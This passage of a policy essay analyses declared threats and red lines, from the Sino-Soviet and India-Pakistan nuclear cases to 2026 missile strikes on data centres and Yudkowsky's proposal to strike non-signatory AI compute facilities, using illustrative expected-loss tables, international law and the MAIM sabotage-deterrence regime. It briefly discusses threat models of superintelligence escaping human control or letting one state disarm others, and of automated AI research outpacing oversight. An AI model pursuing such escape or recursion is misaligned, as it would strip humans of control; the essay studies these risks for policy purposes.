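By 1969 China had nuclear weapons, though it could deliver few of them. That March, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on a disputed river island. Soviet officials then began hinting that they might bomb China's nuclear sites, and in August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to an attack. Michael Gerson argued in a 2010 study that the Chinese took these threats seriously only after the head of the CIA told journalists that Moscow was sounding out other governments. The inquiries may have been more convincing than the public threats because they looked like preparation for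 an attack, though Moscow may have wanted them to leak.

China had been refusing to negotiate but agreed to border talks that autumn, so the threat worked at least partly as compellence. The Soviet Union did not attack, and China kept its nuclear weapons.

India came close to attacking Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, when Pakistan was close to having a nuclear bomb. According to Fuhrmann, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved plans for a raid, but India called it off at the last minute. In 1988 the two countries agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of the sites every January since 1992. The agreement is an early example of rivals stating in advance what they will not attack, rather than when they will use force.

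The agreement did not prevent other attacks. On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. Prime Minister Narendra Modi promised to punish them and their backers. Pakistan's defence minister said his country would use nuclear weapons only if there were "a direct threat to our existence". On 7 May India struck nine sites that it linked to militants and announced that it had avoided military targets. After three days of fighting it also bombed Pakistani air bases, including one close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan fired conventional missiles and drones at Indian bases, and a ceasefire began on 10 May. Modi then said India would answer future terrorist attacks on its own terms and would not give in to nuclear blackmail.

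Ukraine has gone further, against Russia's much larger arsenal. Russia's 2020 nuclear doctrine allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack that endangered "the very existence of the state". On 19 November 2024 President Putin signed a new version that lowered the threshold to a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or its ally Belarus. The new doctrine also treats an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear power's support as a joint attack by both. Both versions allow a nuclear response to attacks on important government or military sites that would disrupt Russia's ability to respond with nuclear weapons.

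On the day Putin signed the new doctrine, Ukraine fired American ballistic missiles into Russia for the first time. On 1 June 2025, after preparing in secret for a year and a half, it attacked bases for nuclear-capable bombers with 117 drones launched from lorries hidden deep inside Russia. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, but American officials thought it had hit about 20 and destroyed about ten.

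| Attack | Nuclear threshold that might apply | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine fires American missiles into Russia, November 2024 | An attack backed by a nuclear power, if it critically threatens Russia's sovereignty or territory | Russia fires a new ballistic missile at the city of Dnipro, without a nuclear warhead |
| India bombs Pakistani air bases, May 2025 | A direct threat to Pakistan's existence | Pakistan attacks Indian bases with conventional weapons |
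| Ukraine attacks Russian bomber bases, June 2025 | An attack on military sites that disrupts nuclear retaliation | Russia bombards Ukrainian cities with conventional missiles and drones |

It is hard to say whether Ukraine or India crossed any of these lines. Russia still had its land-based missiles and submarines after losing the bombers, so it could have responded with nuclear weapons. The Russian government also decides for itself when a threat has become "critical". Such vague wording lets a government hold back without admitting that it was bluffing, which benefits the government and perhaps everybody else, but an adversary learns little about where the real threshold lies.

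### Why a threat that nobody carried out may still be real

None of these attacks led to a nuclear response, but a simple calculation shows that so few cases are only weak evidence that nuclear threats against conventional strikes are empty.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a threat is a pure bluff and a 50% chance that it is real, meaning that each provocation carries a 10% risk of a nuclear reply. Even if the threat is real, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that five provocations in a row will draw no nuclear reply. Five unanswered provocations therefore lower the chance that the threat is real only from 50% to 37% (0.59/1.59). The risk of a nuclear reply to the sixth provocation is 3.7%, compared with 5% for the first. Few governments would accept a 3.7% risk for anything short of a vital interest.

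This calculation assumes that the provocations are similar. If each goes further than the last, the risk of war can rise with each one that draws no response. In the earlier example of a secret red line between 2 and 10, a challenger that has reached 6 without a response is twice as likely to start a war with its next step as it was with its first step beyond 2.

Ukraine's attacks became bolder over time, and it is not obvious whether the bluff calculation or the secret-line calculation fits them better. The bluff calculation is right if Russia never meant to use nuclear weapons over anything Ukraine could do, and the secret-line calculation is right if Russia has a real threshold that Ukraine has not yet reached.

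A second reason for caution is that governments choose which provocations to attempt. NATO kept its troops out of Ukraine, and the United States refused for more than two years to let Ukraine fire American ballistic missiles into Russia. If Russian threats discouraged the most dangerous steps, then Ukraine and its supporters took only the steps they judged fairly safe. In autumn 2022, Ukraine threatened to trap a large Russian force near Kherson. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, American intelligence put the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if its forces collapsed at around 50%. The Russians withdrew in good order, so the estimate was never tested.

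Iran is a non-nuclear example of a state that largely left a threat unexecuted at first but later acted on it. In June 2025 its defence minister threatened to attack American bases across the region. When the United States bombed Iran that month, Iran responded with a single attack that it announced beforehand, and an observer could reasonably have concluded that Iran would not carry out most of its threats. Eight months later Iran attacked the United States' partners all around the Gulf, because its enemies had now killed its supreme leader. A nuclear-armed state that tolerated attacks on some bombers might likewise respond differently to an attack on something it considered essential to its survival.

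A threat to answer a limited conventional strike with nuclear weapons would still probably not be carried out. Russia had good reasons not to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine, and they would probably apply again: nuclear use would have achieved little on the battlefield, angered China and India, and risked bringing NATO into the war. But the record is too short, and the cases too different, to put the risk close to zero.

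### Attacks on data centres in 2026

In 2026 states began to attack commercial data centres with missiles and drones. Before sunrise on 1 March, the day after Khamenei's death, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. According to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, it is highly likely that Iran hit the Emirati sites on purpose. An Iranian news agency published a list of "legitimate targets", including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, only after the attack.

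Iran gave more notice before its next strikes. On 31 March its Revolutionary Guard threatened a list of large American companies in the region. The following day Iran struck an Amazon data centre in Bahrain, although The New Arab's *Iran just threatened to attack US companies* (2026) notes that Amazon was missing from the new list. The Revolutionary Guard also claimed to have hit a data centre in Dubai belonging to Oracle, which it had named. Its statement, quoted in bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026), said that it had warned of such attacks. A company reading the lists would have known that it was in danger but could not have predicted which company would be hit next.

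Iran's enemies attacked data centres too. According to NDTV, an apparently American or Israeli missile hit one belonging to the Iranian state bank Sepah on 11 March. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) reports that by August Iran and the United States had attacked at least five data centres in the Gulf region. The damage lasted, and Amazon said in September that it could not restore access to data held only at two of its sites.

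The most relevant Iranian threat was against Stargate UAE, a site still under construction that is the first part of a planned five-gigawatt AI campus near Abu Dhabi. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named it as a potential target and included a map of its location, which was not publicly known. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that the Emirati government is likely to spread most of the project across the country instead of building it on one site, and is considering putting some facilities underground or inside mountains and adding air defences. The government had already begun reviewing the plan because of the Amazon strikes, so the video was not the only cause. Still, the government responded to the danger by making the facilities harder to destroy rather than giving up the project.

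Any state that announces which facilities it will bomb faces this difficulty. Suppose a surprise strike has a 90% chance of destroying a facility, but an announced one has only a 50% chance, because the builder has had time to bury or disperse it. The attacker loses 1 if it strikes, counting the risk of retaliation, and a further F if the facility survives. If the attacker says nothing, the builder goes ahead and the attacker strikes, with an expected loss of 1 + 0.1F. If the attacker announces its intention, the builder gives up with probability d, and the expected loss is (1 − d)(1 + 0.5F).

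| Cost of a surviving facility (F) | Announcing is better if the chance that the builder gives up exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 27% |
| 10 | 67% |
| 100 | 78% |

The more an attacker fears the facility compared with the retaliation, the more persuasive its declaration has to be to justify giving up surprise. This is awkward for Yudkowsky's argument, since F would be enormous for a government that thought a facility might kill everyone. But the calculation treats the harm from retaliation as fixed. If the builder might respond with nuclear weapons, a strike would risk far more harm to the attacker than the raids on Iraq and Syria did, and a declaration would be worth making even with a lower chance of success.

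In October 2026 Ukraine attacked data centres in Russia, a nuclear-armed state. Russia had been bombing Ukrainian data centres and called this a "forced digital detox". After Ukraine hit a site in the Ryazan region belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine was responding in kind, according to Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox’* (2026). Ukraine struck Yandex facilities three times in four days. The sites house the company's three supercomputers, which use American Nvidia chips that Russia cannot easily replace, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* explains. A few days later Ukraine hit a data centre that Russia's largest bank was building.

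Russia did not use nuclear weapons after Ukraine's conventional attack on AI facilities in Russia, but this was an easy test of Russian restraint. The two countries had been at war for years, and Russia had attacked such targets first. Russia's AI industry is also several years behind the leaders, so it lost nothing that could have decided its future. A peacetime strike by the world's strongest military powers on a project that Russian leaders considered vital would be much more provocative.

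### What the law says about announcing a strike

A government that declares it will bomb a facility in another country may break international law even if it never bombs it. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids "the threat or use of force" against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. Hood and Cormier (2026) explain in *‘All Options Are on the Table’*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that lawyers define a threat as a credible promise to use force, explicit or implicit, that the speaker directs and communicates to a specific state or other entity. The standard for credibility is low, since it is enough that the speaker might carry out the threat.

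Such a threat is lawful only if the force itself would be. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, set out this test in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. Under the UN Charter, a state may use force if the Security Council authorises it, or to defend itself or an ally against an armed attack. The force must also be necessary and proportionate. Chamberlain's guarantee to Poland would have been lawful by this standard, because he promised to help Poland if it was attacked. Most declarations governments make about their allies are of this kind.

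A declaration about an AI compute facility would be different, because building one is not an armed attack. Many lawyers accept that a state may use force before it is attacked if the attack is imminent. The usual standard, from an American diplomatic note of 1841, is a danger that is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Israel argued that bombing Osirak was self-defence, but the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid. In 2004 a panel of experts appointed by the UN Secretary-General agreed that states may strike first against an imminent attack, but said they must take more distant dangers to the Security Council.

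Some governments want a looser test, under which a danger is imminent if this is the last chance to prevent it. Supporters of a strike on an AI facility could use this argument, since a strike would come too late once a dangerous system had escaped control. But self-defence is a response to an attack, and an accident that would kill the builders along with everyone else is hard to describe as an attack. International law has a separate plea of necessity for a state that faces "a grave and imminent peril". The UN's legal commission decided that this plea cannot excuse violations of the most basic rules, and most lawyers think the ban on aggression is one of them.

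In Yudkowsky's example, Russia has not signed the treaty. Under the law of treaties, an agreement creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it, so Russia would not violate the treaty by building what its members had banned. The members could ask the Security Council to authorise force, but Russia could veto this.

A declared policy of striking non-signatories would therefore probably be unlawful under current law, at least where it amounts to a threat against a particular state. Whether it does may depend on its wording. Hood and Cormier argue that most nuclear deterrence policies do not violate Article 2(4), because governments address them to the whole world and the article, as lawyers currently understand it, does not cover general threats. They conclude that American bomber flights over South Korea in 2016 did violate it, because the United States described them as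 a response to North Korea's nuclear test. If the same reasoning applies to conventional threats, a government would take less legal risk by threatening to destroy any facility above a certain size, wherever it was, than by naming Russia. Carrying out the strike would still violate the Charter.

This gives a law-abiding government a reason to be vague about whom it is threatening, though it can still say exactly what it forbids. Vagueness would offer little protection if everyone knew that only one country was building such a facility. Hood and Cormier treated Putin's warning to "any potential aggressor" on the day he invaded Ukraine as a threat against NATO, because the context made clear whom he meant.

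They also judged that threat unlawful, and their reason would apply to a non-signatory that threatened nuclear retaliation. Putin spoke only of responding to an attack, but he seemed to be threatening to use nuclear weapons against an attack of any size, and a nuclear response to most conventional attacks would be neither necessary nor proportionate. But in the 1996 opinion, the judges could not decide whether a state might lawfully use nuclear weapons in an extreme case of self-defence, when its survival was at stake. It would be difficult to argue that losing one building, however valuable, was such a case.

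The non-signatory could lawfully promise a proportionate conventional response, and its allies could lawfully join in. The states that bombed it could not claim self-defence against that response if their strike had been unlawful. Governments have often ignored legal considerations, and Fuhrmann and Kreps found no sign that the prospect of condemnation deterred attackers. But such considerations mattered to India when it decided not to bomb Kahuta and to Bush when he refused to bomb al-Kibar. An adversary that doubted whether several democracies would carry out an announced strike could reasonably take into account the legal advice those governments received.

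## A threatened strike on an AI compute facility

Iran, the United States and Ukraine attacked data centres in 2026 to hurt enemies they were already fighting. In Yudkowsky's example, the attackers are at peace with the country they bomb and strike because they fear what a single data centre might produce.

### What Yudkowsky proposed

In this scenario, Britain, the United States and China have agreed to ban very large training runs. Russia has not signed the agreement, is building a large AI compute facility and promises to answer any conventional attack with nuclear weapons. The three allies would strike the facility even if they were certain that Russia would respond with nuclear weapons.

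Yudkowsky's TIME article, which *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* reprints, asked governments to say openly that preventing extinction by AI mattered more than preventing "a full nuclear exchange", and that allied nuclear powers would run "some risk" of such an exchange to stop large training runs. It did not mention Russia. His 2026 essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* repeats that the allies need not use nuclear weapons first, since a conventional missile would be enough.

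The 2026 essay uses North Korea, which has around 50 nuclear bombs, as its example instead of Russia. Yudkowsky argues that if North Korea stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, diplomats should tell it that the data centre will be destroyed with conventional weapons unless it is shut down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, since that "wouldn't end well for them", but he would accept the risk. This case is much easier for the allies than one in which retaliation is certain.

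He also makes a weaker historical claim than he did in 2023, now saying that many wars, rather than both world wars, began because someone failed to predict a conditional use of force. He mentions one view that Hitler read British warnings himself, without a diplomat to interpret them, and mistook their politeness for weakness. That view is hard to reconcile with Chamberlain's blunt letter of August 1939. His other example is that Saddam Hussein misunderstood American intentions over Kuwait, but the captured Iraqi records make this doubtful.

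Yudkowsky cites the Osirak raid as a precedent but concedes that it would be extraordinary for an alliance to declare that it intends to strike a non-signatory.

He would want the allies to declare it even if their fear was mistaken, because they might still act on that fear, and the facility's owner would want to know that in advance.

### Who is warning and who is threatening

The allied statement is a warning, because the allies would want to strike even if they had said nothing. Russia's promise of nuclear retaliation is closer to a threat. Retaliating would not restore the destroyed facility and would risk Russia's destruction by three nuclear powers. Russia's main reason to retaliate would be to protect its reputation or discourage further strikes.

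The threat to retaliate might still be genuine. Russian leaders could have given officers standing orders to retaliate, or could mistake the airstrike for the start of an attack on their nuclear forces. But a threat works by making the other side's preferred course seem worse than giving it up, and it may fail against people who think giving it up would mean extinction.

### When the allies would strike

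Whether the allied statement is a warning depends on what the allies think they would lose by striking and by not striking. Let p be their estimate of the probability of extinction if the facility runs, s the chance that a strike prevents it, and q the chance of a nuclear reply. Let E be the loss from extinction and N the loss from the nuclear reply.

If the allies do nothing, they expect to lose p × E. If they strike, the expected loss from the facility falls to (1 − s) × p × E, but they add an expected loss of q × N from retaliation. Striking is therefore better when

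s × p × E > q × N.

Suppose E is 100 and N is 30. The allies should then strike only if p is higher than the figure in this table.

| | Retaliation certain (q = 100%) | Retaliation unlikely (q = 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Strike certain to prevent extinction (s = 1) | 30% | 6% |
| Strike has an even chance of preventing it (s = 0.5) | 60% | 12% |

These values are illustrative, and people disagree about all of them. A single nuclear weapon fired at a remote base would rate far below 30 on this scale, and an all-out war might rate much higher. Someone who counts all the people who would never be born might put E at 3,000 instead of 100, which would lower the first threshold from 30% to 1%. On that view, governments could justify risking nuclear war on very weak evidence, which many people would take as a reason to distrust the calculation.

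The formula helps clarify the dispute over the TIME article. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objects that Yudkowsky wants people to fear a hypothetical danger from AI more than the likelihood that his own proposals would cause a nuclear war. This objection combines the question of which disaster is worse with the question of whether to strike. Nearly everyone would agree that extinction is worse than nuclear war (E is greater than N). But whether to strike also depends on the three probabilities, so someone who thought p was tiny could agree with Yudkowsky that extinction is worse and still think the strike insane.

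A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* said much the same. He wrote that nearly everyone would agree the proposals were deranged if the risk was about 1%, and that everyone would support them if it was 50% or more. This mostly fits the table, since 1% is below all four thresholds and 50% is above three of them. Yudkowsky thinks that anyone who builds a sufficiently powerful AI under present conditions will kill everyone, so his p is close to 100%.

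Many other people who worry about AI give much lower figures. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) report that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%. They also cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI outperformed humans at every task. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, and argue that even a 10% risk is unacceptable and justifies a worldwide halt.

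That may be a good argument for a treaty, but it does not justify a strike when retaliation is certain. With p at 10% and s at 1, the allies should strike only if q is below 33%. The expert figure also covers the whole future of AI, so the figure for one Russian facility should probably be lower.

The strike also has to work. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, the TIME proposal's key assumption is that outsiders can detect dangerous progress and that interrupting it will prevent AI smarter than humans. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that strikes could do more than delay such AI. They point out that software and chips keep improving, so developers will eventually be able to pass today's frontier without large data centres.

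If Russia rebuilt the facility twice, the allies might have to strike three times. With a 20% chance of a nuclear reply each time, the chance of at least one nuclear reply would be 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. To justify the whole campaign, p would have to be about 15% instead of 6%. The delay might still be worthwhile if researchers used it to make AI safer.

The formula compares striking only with doing nothing. If sanctions or sabotage could cut p from 10% to 5%, below the 6% threshold, without any risk of nuclear war, they would remove the case for bombing.

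### The dangerous zone

Russia's decision depends on its own view of the danger and on what it thinks the allies believe. Suppose it gains 10 if the facility works and loses 100 if everyone dies. If it doesn't fear a strike, it will build if it thinks p is below about 9%. Suppose also that everyone agrees s is 1 and q is 20%, so the allies will strike if they think p is above 6%.

| Russia's own estimate of p | What Russia thinks the allies believe | What the allies believe | Result |
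|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 2% | Russia builds, and the allies leave it alone |
| 2% | 2% | 15% | Russia builds, and the allies strike |
| 2% | 15% | 15% | Russia expects a strike and does not build |
| 15% | 15% | 15% | Russia would not want to build anyway |

The second row is the dangerous one. Russia thinks the danger is below the threshold and assumes that the allies privately agree, but the allies think it is well above the threshold. An early declaration is meant to move both sides to the third row, which it can do without changing Russia's view of AI.

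*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a leader who might be in this position. He thinks superintelligence has a 95% chance of bringing its creator great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. With the payoffs above, building is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 to him. The page suggests that even he would probably not take on a coalition of great powers that had been "crystal clear" about its intentions.

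A clash is possible even when both sides agree about the danger. If both put the danger, p, at 8%, Russia wants to build and the allies want to strike, because Russia would keep the benefits of success while the allies would share only the risk. Russia therefore needs to know how large the allies think the danger is and what they would do about a danger of that size.

The allies can also misjudge Russia. If they put p at 15%, they should strike only if the chance of nuclear retaliation is below 50%. Russia therefore has good reason to persuade them that the chance is higher. If it succeeds, their declaration turns from a warning into a threat they would rather not carry out. If Russia really would retaliate but fails to convince them, they will start a nuclear war they would otherwise have avoided.

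With these numbers, p must be above 30% for the declaration to remain a warning whatever Russia promises. Yudkowsky's scenario assumes something like this. For allies who are worried but less certain, reading Russia correctly is just as important, and Russia would make the same promise if it were bluffing.

### Proving that the fear is real

A government that only wanted to keep a rival weak could also claim to be terrified of AI. The allies therefore need to show that their fear is real by doing something such a government would be unwilling to do. The most convincing step is probably to give up whatever they forbid other countries to do.

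Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would require the United States and China to cap the size of training runs, stop research that could lead to superintelligence and let inspectors stay in their large data centres. It would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would lose its lead, that its companies and financial markets would suffer, and that inspections might reveal secrets. Joining the treaty would be an informative signal because the United States would have to accept these losses and risks.

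Suppose that developing more powerful AI is worth 10 to the United States, holding Russia back is worth 3, and extinction would be a loss of 100. A US government that privately thought AI was safe would not sign an agreement to limit AI as a pretext for holding Russia back, because it would give up 10 to gain 3. A government that saw a 15% chance of extinction would sign, because it would give up 10 to avoid an expected loss of 15.

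The signal would be weaker if the leading countries could stop while they were ahead. Scher and colleagues would let members keep using existing AI systems, subject to monitoring. If the United States therefore lost only 2 by stopping, it would benefit from doing so even if its stated reason were a pretext, because it would gain 3 by holding Russia back. Russian officials could reasonably suspect that the leading countries had decided to end the race while they were winning it. Sharing access to those systems and letting Russian inspectors into American data centres would help to allay that suspicion.

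The limits also need to be in place well before any strike. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. A Russian planner who saw American and Chinese companies still training larger models would have had good reason to think that both governments' estimates of p were low.

Some rivals may doubt that anyone sincerely fears superintelligence. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that influential people in China appear more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. People who think a danger is imaginary are likely to look for another motive. Distrust is also a problem among those who take superintelligence seriously. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that an American promise to use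 superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

To be deterred, Russia has to believe both that the allies will strike if it refuses and that it will be safe if it complies. The allies' motive therefore matters. If Russia suspected that their stated reason was a pretext, it might be more certain that the attack was coming, but it would also expect new demands after it gave way, and so would have less reason to give way.

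The draft treaty is meant to provide that assurance. Article XII covers the use of force, and the short version on the book's website makes military action a last resort, to be used only after sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council unless time is short. A member may not use a strike to seize territory, change a government or take resources. A member that strikes must explain publicly, at the time or as soon as security allows, what it attacked and what would make it stop.

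These rules would give Russia a standard to hold the allies to, but an insincere government could easily sign them. A single member could decide that the evidence was credible and strike, and the treaty's Executive Council would judge the strike afterwards. The Council's first members would be the United States and China, so the attackers might be judging themselves. The draft also forbids members to retaliate against a proper strike, but that ban would not bind Russia as a non-signatory.

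Scher and colleagues write that similar agreements often leave the use of force implicit. They made it explicit because they think clarity makes deterrence more effective, and because it let them say when force would be an abuse. The second reason is a good one even for people who doubt the first, since a vague threat sets no clear limit on the use of force.

### Is this nuclear blackmail?

Some of Yudkowsky's critics call his plan nuclear blackmail. If China threatened to bomb American data centres unless the United States closed its leading AI companies within six months, the Americans would probably refuse. They would suspect a bluff and fear that giving in would bring further demands from China and from others who had seen the threat work. By the deadline the Americans might have moved their most valuable chips underground, and China would have to back down or start a war.

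This objection is strong against an ultimatum from one state to another, but weaker against a rule that several great powers already apply to themselves. A government that obeys such a rule has not shown that it will give in to every demand, and it can point to others that have accepted the same limits. Yudkowsky compares the force behind his treaty to the force behind ordinary law, which he says should be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided."

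The allies can also make the same charge in return, since if they always gave way to a promise of nuclear retaliation, any nuclear power could protect any project by making one. That is a fair reply, but it does not make retaliation less likely. A proud government that thought the danger imaginary might see no difference between a general rule and an ultimatum, especially if it was the only country breaking the rule.

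### Acting on an uncertain danger

Nobody can measure p, and averaging its possible values can lead the allies to strike too soon. Suppose they think p is equally likely to be 1% or 20%. The average is 10.5%, above the 6% threshold, so striking at once seems better than doing nothing. With q at 20%, the strike has an expected loss of 6, compared with 10.5 from leaving the facility alone.

But if they could find out before the facility started running which figure was right, they would strike only if it was 20%. Their expected loss would then be 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5. An unconditional pledge to strike would give up this advantage. It might be better for the allies to declare that they will destroy the facility unless inspectors can establish that its owners are not using it for a forbidden training run. This would be less simple than Yudkowsky's version, but it would give both sides a way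 to avoid a strike.

Another reply to Yudkowsky is that a world frightened enough to risk nuclear war would also be frightened enough to spend enormous sums on making AI safe, which should lower p. That would help only if researchers succeeded before the facility started running; if they had not, the allies would still have to decide what to do.

### Countries that never agreed

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* thought Israel had been right to bomb the Osirak reactor, but denied that the raid was a precedent because no treaty had authorised it. He knew of no treaty that authorised force against a non-signatory that had not attacked first. Even when experts feared that nuclear weapons would spread much further than they did, he argued, governments did not sign an agreement to bomb anyone they suspected of having a reactor. He thought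 such an agreement about AI would be "very incendiary".

The threat would also seem unjust to many countries. A poor state might want a large facility to develop medicines, and richer states would be threatening to bomb it unless it stopped, under a treaty it had never accepted. The commenter who thought the proposals deranged if the risk was 1% also warned of "GPU imperialism", referring to the type of chip used to train AI.

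Yudkowsky's best answer is that the people a superintelligence might kill did not consent either. If a product endangers only its customers, he would let them decide whether to take the risk, but superintelligence "kills people standing on the other side of the planet." A facility with a 6% chance of killing all 8 billion people would kill 480 million on average, nearly all of them outside the country that built it. Most people would accept that this risk gives outsiders some right to interfere.

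That right is much stronger if p is 30% than if it is 1%, and the country under threat would have no say in which figure the allies used. The people who might die in nuclear retaliation, some of them in neutral countries, would not have consented to the strike. Scher and colleagues would give countries that join the treaty continued access to AI chips under supervision, and would permit specialised work on subjects such as drug discovery. But they would also let the Executive Council amend the treaty by itself, so a member might later be bound by rules it had no vote on. Giving other countries a real vote would make the treaty fairer and probably easier to enforce.

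### Hiding, dispersing and hurrying

Losing surprise also changes when the allies would want to strike. If a declaration led Russia to bury or disperse its chips, s might fall from 0.9 to 0.5, as in the earlier comparison of surprise and announced strikes. With q at 20%, the allies' threshold would rise from 6.7% to 12%. Allies who put p at 10% would want to carry out a surprise strike, but would no longer want to strike once Russia had responded to the declaration, so a threat they meant when they made it would become a bluff.

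Hiding also makes mistakes more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss MAIM, a proposed regime in which states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. They describe a state that considers firing missiles at a data centre because it wrongly believes its rival is training an advanced system there. They add that if AI projects became secure against hacking and covert sabotage, missiles might be the only threat left.

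The best reply is to speak early and control the supply of chips. Scher and colleagues point out that frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, that one company in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and that a single Dutch company builds the machines needed to make them. If members stopped selling chips to non-members before a project began, Russia would have much less to hide. But this advantage may not last. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, or 243 over five years, so they also want to restrict research.

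A declaration might also make Russia hurry to try to finish before the allies were ready to strike. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a reason fear of extinction might not slow Russia down. If rivals are racing for a prize that only the winner gets, and a disaster would kill them all whoever caused it, the size of the disaster does not affect any rival's decision.

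In a simplified version, superintelligence has a 20% chance of killing everyone, whoever builds it. Russia's payoff is 10 if it builds superintelligence first and everyone survives, 0 if the allies build it first and everyone survives, and -100 if everyone dies.

| | The allies would build it anyway | The allies have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Russia builds it first | −12 | −12 |
| Russia waits | −20 | 0 |

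If the allies would build it anyway, Russia gains 8 by going first. That gain would still be 8 if extinction counted as 200, because Russia would face the same danger either way. Telling Russia more about the danger would therefore not slow it down.

If the allies have stopped, Russia waits, because waiting avoids the danger. Tan notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon found something similar in 2025 for rivals that had not yet started racing. In their model, both rivals hold back if the expected harm from a dangerous AI is greater than the advantage of being first. Tan also proposes making the winner share the prize. In this example, if the winner had to hand over half, Russia would get 5 whoever won and would have no reason to hurry.

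The limits that show the allies' fear is real can also slow Russia down, if Russia can check that the allies are keeping to them.

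## What line around AI development a state could declare

Yudkowsky's declaration would forbid "large" AI compute facilities without saying how large. A government that meant to enforce it would need a line that was clear to foreign planners, and its own intelligence agencies would have to be able to detect a crossing while there was still time to respond. The main candidates are a ban on fully automated AI research, a ban on particular dangerous capabilities, a limit on the computation used in training, and a limit on how many chips anyone may gather in one place without monitoring.

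### Deterrence by sabotage

Much of the debate about such lines began when Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) described Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect great powers to respond to "any state's aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" with preventive sabotage. A rival that built superintelligence and kept control of it might be able to disarm every other state, and if it lost control, everyone might die. Other states would have reason to stop the project in either case, so MAIM could appeal even to governments that don't share Yudkowsky's fear of extinction.

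States would respond in steps, starting with espionage and moving on to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres. Finally, they might attack targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to clarify this escalation ladder so that their readiness to use it becomes common knowledge, meaning that every government knows of it and knows that the others do too. They also recommend building data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer civilians. A state that left its data centres exposed in this way would send a costly signal that it was not planning a secret dash for superintelligence, since a state with such a plan would want to protect them.

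The name MAIM deliberately recalls Mutual Assured Destruction, but a state under MAIM threatens to attack before its rival finishes an AI project, rather than to retaliate after a nuclear attack. This is mostly deterrence by denial, and it works only if the state notices the project in time.

### Seven conditions

In April 2025 MIRI drew up a checklist from the general literature on deterrence and applied it to MAIM. For a threat to work:

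1. A state must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line.
2. The defender must be able to monitor the line.
3. The defender must be able to explain the line clearly.
4. Others must believe that the defender can carry out its threat.
5. They must also believe that it would.
6. The threatened loss must outweigh what the other state would gain by going ahead.
7. The other state must respond to costs and benefits.

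MIRI thinks that MAIM's biggest weakness is the lack of a line that meets the first three conditions.

### Fully automated AI research

Hendrycks gives the example of a line against running thousands of AI systems that do AI research without human researchers, which he calls an intelligence recursion. If AI systems designed their own successors, a lead of a few months could become an enormous lead in ability, and people would have little control over the result. This line has the advantage of permitting almost everything AI companies do today.

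A foreign state would struggle to detect when someone had crossed a line against automated AI research. From outside, a data centre running automated researchers looks much like one running programming assistants for customers. Intelligence agencies would need informants, intercepted messages or stolen records to tell them apart, though they might also notice that a company had moved many of its chips from serving customers to internal work.

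States might have little time left to act once they noticed that a recursion had begun. MIRI calls the start of a recursion the latest point at which anyone could react, and worries that the recursion could move too fast for outsiders to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in AI Frontiers in September 2025 that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. Suppose an intelligence agency needs three months to be confident that a recursion has begun, and its government needs two more to warn the builder and attack. The attack would come seven months before superintelligence if the recursion takes a year, but a month after it if the recursion takes four months.

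AI is automating research piece by piece. AI systems now write most of the code at the leading AI companies. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. It has found that this length grows exponentially, with a doubling time of months.

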